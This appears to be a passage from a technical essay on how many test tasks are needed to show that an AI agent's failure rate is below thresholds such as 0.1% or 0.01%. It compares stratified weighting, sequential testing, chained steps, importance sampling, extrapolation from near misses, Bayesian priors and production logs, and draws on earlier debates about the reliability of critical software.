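A task suite with equal numbers of each type would give a failure rate of 2.0%, more than seven times the company's actual rate. To correct this, the tester measures each type separately and averages the rates, weighting each by that type's share of the company's requests. If foreign-currency requests later rise from 2% to 4% of the total and full refunds fall by the same amount, the tester can calculate the new rate, 0.37%, without running the agent again.

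With nₖ tasks of each type, the standard error of the weighted rate is

SE = √( Σ wₖ² × pₖ(1 − pₖ) / nₖ )

Common types of task need the most data because they affect the overall failure rate most. Suppose the agent passes 100 tasks of each of the three types. With only 100 full refunds tested, it could still fail 3% of them, and therefore 2.7% of all requests, since full refunds make up 90% of requests. If the 300 tasks had instead been a random sample of requests, the upper limit on the overall failure rate would have been 1%.

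A general-purpose suite can't copy the mix of tasks at a particular company, so its designers have to choose the weights. Suppose a suite has one family of 20 similar tasks and ten unrelated tasks, and the agent fails one of the unrelated ones. The failure rate is 3.3% if every task counts equally, 9.1% if every family does, and 6.9% with METR's square-root weights. Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves under all three schemes because each measures something different. For example, weighting tasks equally gives the failure rate on a randomly chosen task, while weighting families equally gives the rate when the family is chosen at random first.

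### Separate claims for ten types

Spreading 299 tasks over ten types is enough to show a failure rate below 1% for that mixture, if the agent passes them all. But each type has only about 30 tasks, so the agent could still fail almost 10% of any one type. To show a rate below 1% for every type, the tester needs 299 tasks of each, or 2,990 in total. Showing a rate below 0.1% for every type would take about 30,000 tasks, which would cost around $10 million at the earlier estimate of $1 million for 3,000 tasks.

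Making ten claims at once requires even more tasks, because each test adds another chance of wrongly passing an agent. Keeping the chance of any wrong pass below 5% takes 528 tasks per type.

Good agents would also struggle to pass. An agent that fails 0.1% of tasks of every type has a 74% chance of completing all 299 tasks of one type, but only a 5% chance of doing so for all ten types. Allowing up to two failures in 628 tasks of each type raises the chance of passing all ten to 77%, but requires 6,280 tasks in total.

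### When is it reasonable to combine types?

These totals are unnecessary if the agent's failures share a cause that is equally likely on every type of task. For example, an agent might submit its work without checking it in one run out of 1,000, whatever the task. A suite of 3,000 tasks spread over ten types would then measure this failure rate as precisely as 3,000 tasks of a single type, and the result would apply to all ten.

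Kwa and colleagues found some failures of this general kind. In 12 of 31 failed runs, an agent using GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed, which could ruin almost any task with several steps. Progress also seems to carry over to some extent. METR found that horizons for visual computer use were growing about as fast as those for software, although roughly two years behind.

Testers can also combine types partially. If an agent fails x of n tasks of one type, a simple estimate of its failure rate on that type is

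(x + mμ) / (n + m)

Here μ is the average failure rate over all types, and m is larger when the types are more alike. Suppose the agent fails 2 of 100 tasks of one type and μ is 0.5%. The estimate for that type is 0.8% if m is 400 and 1.5% if m is 50.

The tester has to estimate m from how much failure rates vary between types, and a handful of failures give little evidence of that. Suppose a suite has ten types of task in equal numbers, and an agent fails three tasks. If every type has the same failure rate, there is a 72% chance that the failures are all of different types. If one type has ten times the failure rate of the others, the chance is still 39%. Seeing three different types therefore favours equal rates over this alternative by less than two to one.

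Reading the three failed runs may be more informative than counting them. If the agent misread a currency symbol each time, the failures are weak evidence about tasks that involve no money. If it submitted its work without checking it, it could fail the same way on any type of task.

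## Can the question be answered with fewer tasks?

A tester can reduce the average number of tasks by about a third just by stopping as soon as the results are clear. Deciding whether an agent fails 0.01% or 0.1% of easy tasks, for example, takes 2,994 tasks if the tester fixes the number in advance. Larger savings depend on assumptions about how the agent fails, some of which are as hard to check as the failure rate itself.

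### Stopping early

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, in which the tester updates the likelihood ratio after every task. In this example, each failure multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.1% rate by 10, and each pass multiplies them by 0.9991. If α is the false-positive rate and 1 − β is the power, the tester stops when the ratio reaches one of two limits:

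- (1 − β)/α or more: conclude that the rate is 0.1%
- β/(1 − α) or less: conclude that the rate is 0.01%

With a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, the limits are 16 and 0.21. The test therefore ends in favour of 0.01% if the agent passes the first 1,731 tasks, and in favour of 0.1% if it fails two of the first 2,037. If the agent fails only once, early on, the tester needs about 4,290 tasks to conclude that its rate is 0.01%.

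Adding up the exact probabilities shows that the test takes an average of about 1,900 tasks if the true rate is 0.1% and 2,200 if it is 0.01%. Wald's approximate formula gives lower averages, about 1,400 and 2,000, because it assumes that the test ends with the ratio exactly at a limit, while a single failure can push it far past the limit of 16. Around 15% of tests run longer than 2,994 tasks.

The tester must set the limits beforehand and present the tasks in random order, since a run of unusually easy tasks at the start could end the test too soon. Stopping early saves much more if the tester builds the tasks in batches of a few hundred as the test proceeds. If all 3,000 are already built, it saves only the cost of running and checking the unused ones, which is a small part of the total.

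### Chaining easy steps

Testers can also join easy steps into a long chain that fails if any step fails. Over 1,000 steps, an error rate of 0.1% per step gives a 63% chance of failure, and a rate of 0.01% gives 9.5%. Because these chances are so far apart, four chains are enough to reject the 0.01% rate if at least two fail. Rejecting the 0.1% rate takes six chains, of which at most one can fail.

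The calculation assumes that steps fail independently, that the error rate stays constant along the chain and that the agent never repairs a mistake. An agent that makes errors on 0.1% of steps but repairs nine in ten of those errors would look like one with a 0.01% error rate. An agent whose error rate starts at 0.01% and rises steadily to 0.19% by the last step will fail 63% of chains, the same share as an agent with a constant rate of 0.1%.

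Some AI systems make errors more often as a task goes on. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave systems a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the system received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Most of the systems were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. Their accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

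To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the systems' earlier answers with right and wrong ones in chosen proportions. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more mistakes a system made at turn 100. With a fully correct history, the largest systems were nearly perfect at that turn. Earlier errors did not affect versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering, so the problem may be smaller for today's agents, most of which reason in this way.

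Sinha and colleagues also measured how many steps of addition leading 2025 systems could complete in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps, which implies an error rate of about 0.01% per step if the rate is constant. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432 (0.05%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120 (0.19%). Chains can therefore reveal very small error rates, at least for one simple operation.

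Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, kept errors from building up by giving every step to a fresh copy of the AI system. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, which got roughly 1 in 1,000 moves wrong when its answers were short. At that rate, the model would have almost no chance of finishing the puzzle unaided.

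They therefore asked for several answers at each step and accepted a move once it was three votes ahead of any other, a rule inspired by Wald's test. If the error rate per answer is e and a move must lead by k votes, the chance of completing s steps is at least

(1 + (e/(1 − e))ᵏ)⁻ˢ

With e at 0.1% and k at 3, this is 99.9%. The system did solve the puzzle without an error.

The votes also provide rare evidence on whether very uncommon failures repeat. In two runs over the same 10,000 steps, GPT-4.1 mini never failed the same step twice. But at an error rate of 1 in 1,000, each run would have had only about ten errors, so the chance of failing a step again could still be as high as 26%. In the full puzzle, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than would be expected if errors were independent, especially when the researchers accepted very long or badly formatted answers. One step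 needed 18 votes, although it looked no harder than the others.

Chaining saves much less work if the claim is about varied tasks. The steps in each of these chains were all additions or all disk moves, so even thousands of them give little evidence about other easy tasks, much as reruns of one task would. A tester could chain 1,000 unrelated tasks instead, but would still have to build each one.

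### Testing the riskiest tasks

If the tester can guess which tasks an agent is likely to fail, importance sampling makes use of the guess. The tester includes more of the risky tasks than the agent would meet in real use, then gives each of them less weight. The estimated failure rate from n tasks is

(1/n) × Σ wᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is 1 if the agent fails task i and 0 if it passes. The weight wᵢ is the chance of drawing the task in real use divided by the chance of drawing it in the test.

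Suppose an agent fails 0.1% of tasks overall, and the tester can identify a tenth of the tasks that accounts for 90% of the failures. The most precise test takes half its tasks from that tenth. With that split, about 1,070 tasks give as precise an estimate of the failure rate as 2,994 random ones.

The method is less useful for showing that a rate is low. If the agent passes all 535 of the supposedly safe tasks in this test, it could still fail 0.56% of such tasks, and therefore 0.5% of all tasks. Passing 1,070 random tasks would give an upper limit of 0.28%. Importance sampling can give a lower limit than that only if the tester trusts the guess about which tasks are safe.

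Recent results suggest that good guesses are hard to make. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing a fifth of the tasks from each of ten agent test suites. In one method, an AI system read each task's description and picked the tasks it judged hardest. On SWE-bench Verified, agents failed a median of 53 of the 100 tasks it chose, compared with 27.4 of 100 random tasks. This method would help a developer who wants examples of failures to fix.

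The same method was far worse than random choice at estimating the success rate, with a median error of 25.8 percentage points compared with 3.3. Asgari and colleagues did not reweight the results, and reweighting could not have corrected this sample because the easier 400 tasks had no chance of being selected. The best method on this suite grouped tasks by features such as software project and description length, then took one from each group in turn. Its median error was 1.8 points.

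A tester could use the AI judge for importance sampling by also including some of the easier tasks, but the gain would be small. An agent using GPT-5.2 Codex failed 136 tasks in the full suite, and the judge's 100 tasks contained 39% of them. If the judge were equally good at finding the failures of an agent that fails 0.1% of tasks, importance sampling would reduce the number of tasks needed by only about 4%. Nobody has shown that a judge can do even this well on easy tasks; the median failure rates in the ten suites ranged from 27% to 77%.

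### Extrapolating from near misses

An agent may pass a task but come close to failing it. If the tester can measure how close, for example by finding that the agent fails 3 of 100 reruns, even a suite without a clear failure contains information about rare failures.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this idea to predict how often AI systems would give harmful answers. They measured the probability p that each query would draw out a particular harmful answer, and converted it to a score:

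ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest score among n queries rises linearly with ln n. Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to far more queries.

When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, their forecasts for harmful answers were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes and AI systems, the figure was 72%. They also predicted what share of queries would exceed a chosen probability, which is closer to a failure rate. These forecasts were wrong by a factor of six or seven on average. That is barely accurate enough to tell 0.1% from 0.01%, and not accurate enough to separate the logistic and Weibull predictions for one-minute tasks, which differ by a factor of three.

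The approach could still be good value for a rough estimate. Running 900 agent tasks 100 times each would cost about $45,000 at 50 cents a run, while making 90,000 separate tasks would cost around $30 million at the earlier rate. But the extrapolation works only if severe failures lie on the same curve as near misses. An agent that always misreads one date format but makes no other errors would show no near misses on a suite without that format.

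Jones and colleagues also assumed that the test queries came from the same population as later queries. They noted that people trying to misuse a system may change their queries in response to how it behaves.

### Using prior evidence

A Bayesian analysis can include evidence from before the test, such as the record of an earlier version of the agent. Suppose the agent either never fails tasks of this kind or fails 0.1% of them. A tester who starts with even odds needs 2,943 passes in a row to reduce the probability of the 0.1% rate to 5%. If earlier evidence makes the tester 90% sure that the agent never fails, 747 passes are enough. A tester who starts at 95% needs no test, but is then relying entirely on the earlier evidence.

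*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) considers how well people can judge that a program contains no faults. A short conventional program can be completely correct. The claim that an AI agent has no faults is harder to defend, because its output varies between runs and it may have a small chance of error on every task.

The record of an earlier version is more useful if the tester discounts it, for example by counting 2,000 past successes as 1,000 successful tests of the new version. But the right discount depends on how much the agent has changed, and an update can introduce failures that the old version never had.

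### Logs of real use

The company with 1,000 refund requests a day collects 30,000 results in a month. Those results would be just enough to show a failure rate below 0.01% if every request were independent and the company knew the agent had handled them all correctly.

The company usually doesn't know what share of errors customers report, and customers who receive too much money may never complain. Suppose customers complain about nine wrong refunds in a month. The failure rate is 0.06% if they report half of all errors, but 0.3% if they report a tenth. More months of logs would give a more precise count of complaints, but would not show what share of errors customers report.

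Comparing two sources of error reports can help estimate the total number of errors. Suppose an automatic check of the same requests finds 12 errors, including four of the nine that customers reported. If the check is as likely to find errors that customers miss as errors they report, it catches about four-ninths of all errors, so the total is about 27. In practice, obvious errors are likely to appear on both lists, which would make this estimate too low.

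The company could instead check a random sample of 3,000 requests, which would cost about $26,000 at the earlier rate. But the result applies to past requests and may not hold after the company changes the agent or gives it new types of work.

### The earlier argument about software

Engineers faced a similar problem with the software in aircraft and nuclear plants. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure would be about ten billion hours, so seeing one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

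Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One was to extrapolate from how a program's failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs. In one experiment, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Extending the trend, they calculated that the program would need 23 fixes, and that finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut was to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. Two versions that each fail once in 100,000 inputs would fail together only once in ten billion if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli argued that experiments cannot establish independence at such low rates. The repeated errors in the Towers of Hanoi experiment give reason to doubt that voting copies of an AI system would fail independently.

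Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, likewise argued that engineers often cannot demonstrate the reliability that critical software needs. In a simple Bayesian calculation that treats every failure rate as equally likely at the start, a system that has passed all 3,000 of its tests has a 50% chance of passing the next 3,000 and only a 9% chance of passing the next 30,000. Littlewood later concluded, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are fairly modest.

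*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argued that measurement is still worthwhile and is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, so engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* questioned whether software needs such low failure rates. For the refund company, a second check that catches nine in ten errors would reduce harm as much as a tenfold improvement in the agent, and would be easier to test because there would be more errors to test it on.

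The argument against testing is much weaker for the failure rates considered here. A failure rate of one in 10,000 is 100,000 times as high as one in a billion, and about 30,000 tasks without a failure are enough to rule it out. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, their example takes 1.32 years instead of 1.14 million years. Testers of AI agents can also run many copies at once, so the main obstacle is making and scoring varied tasks.

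For telling a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.01%, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Saving in the examples | Assumption that pays for it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | 1,900–2,200 tasks on average instead of 2,994 | Tasks are independent and come in random order |
| Chaining steps | Four to six chains of 1,000 steps | Errors are independent, stay equally likely along the chain and go unrepaired |
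| Importance sampling | About 1,070 tasks with a very good guess, or about 2,860 with one as good as the AI judge's | The tester knows roughly where failures are concentrated |
| Extrapolating from near misses | 900 tasks in place of 90,000, often with a large error | Severe failures lie on the same curve as near misses |
| Prior evidence | 747 clean tasks instead of 2,943 | The tester is right to be 90% sure beforehand |
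| Logs of real use | Most of the cost of making tasks, but not of checking them | Past requests resemble future ones, and checks find the errors |
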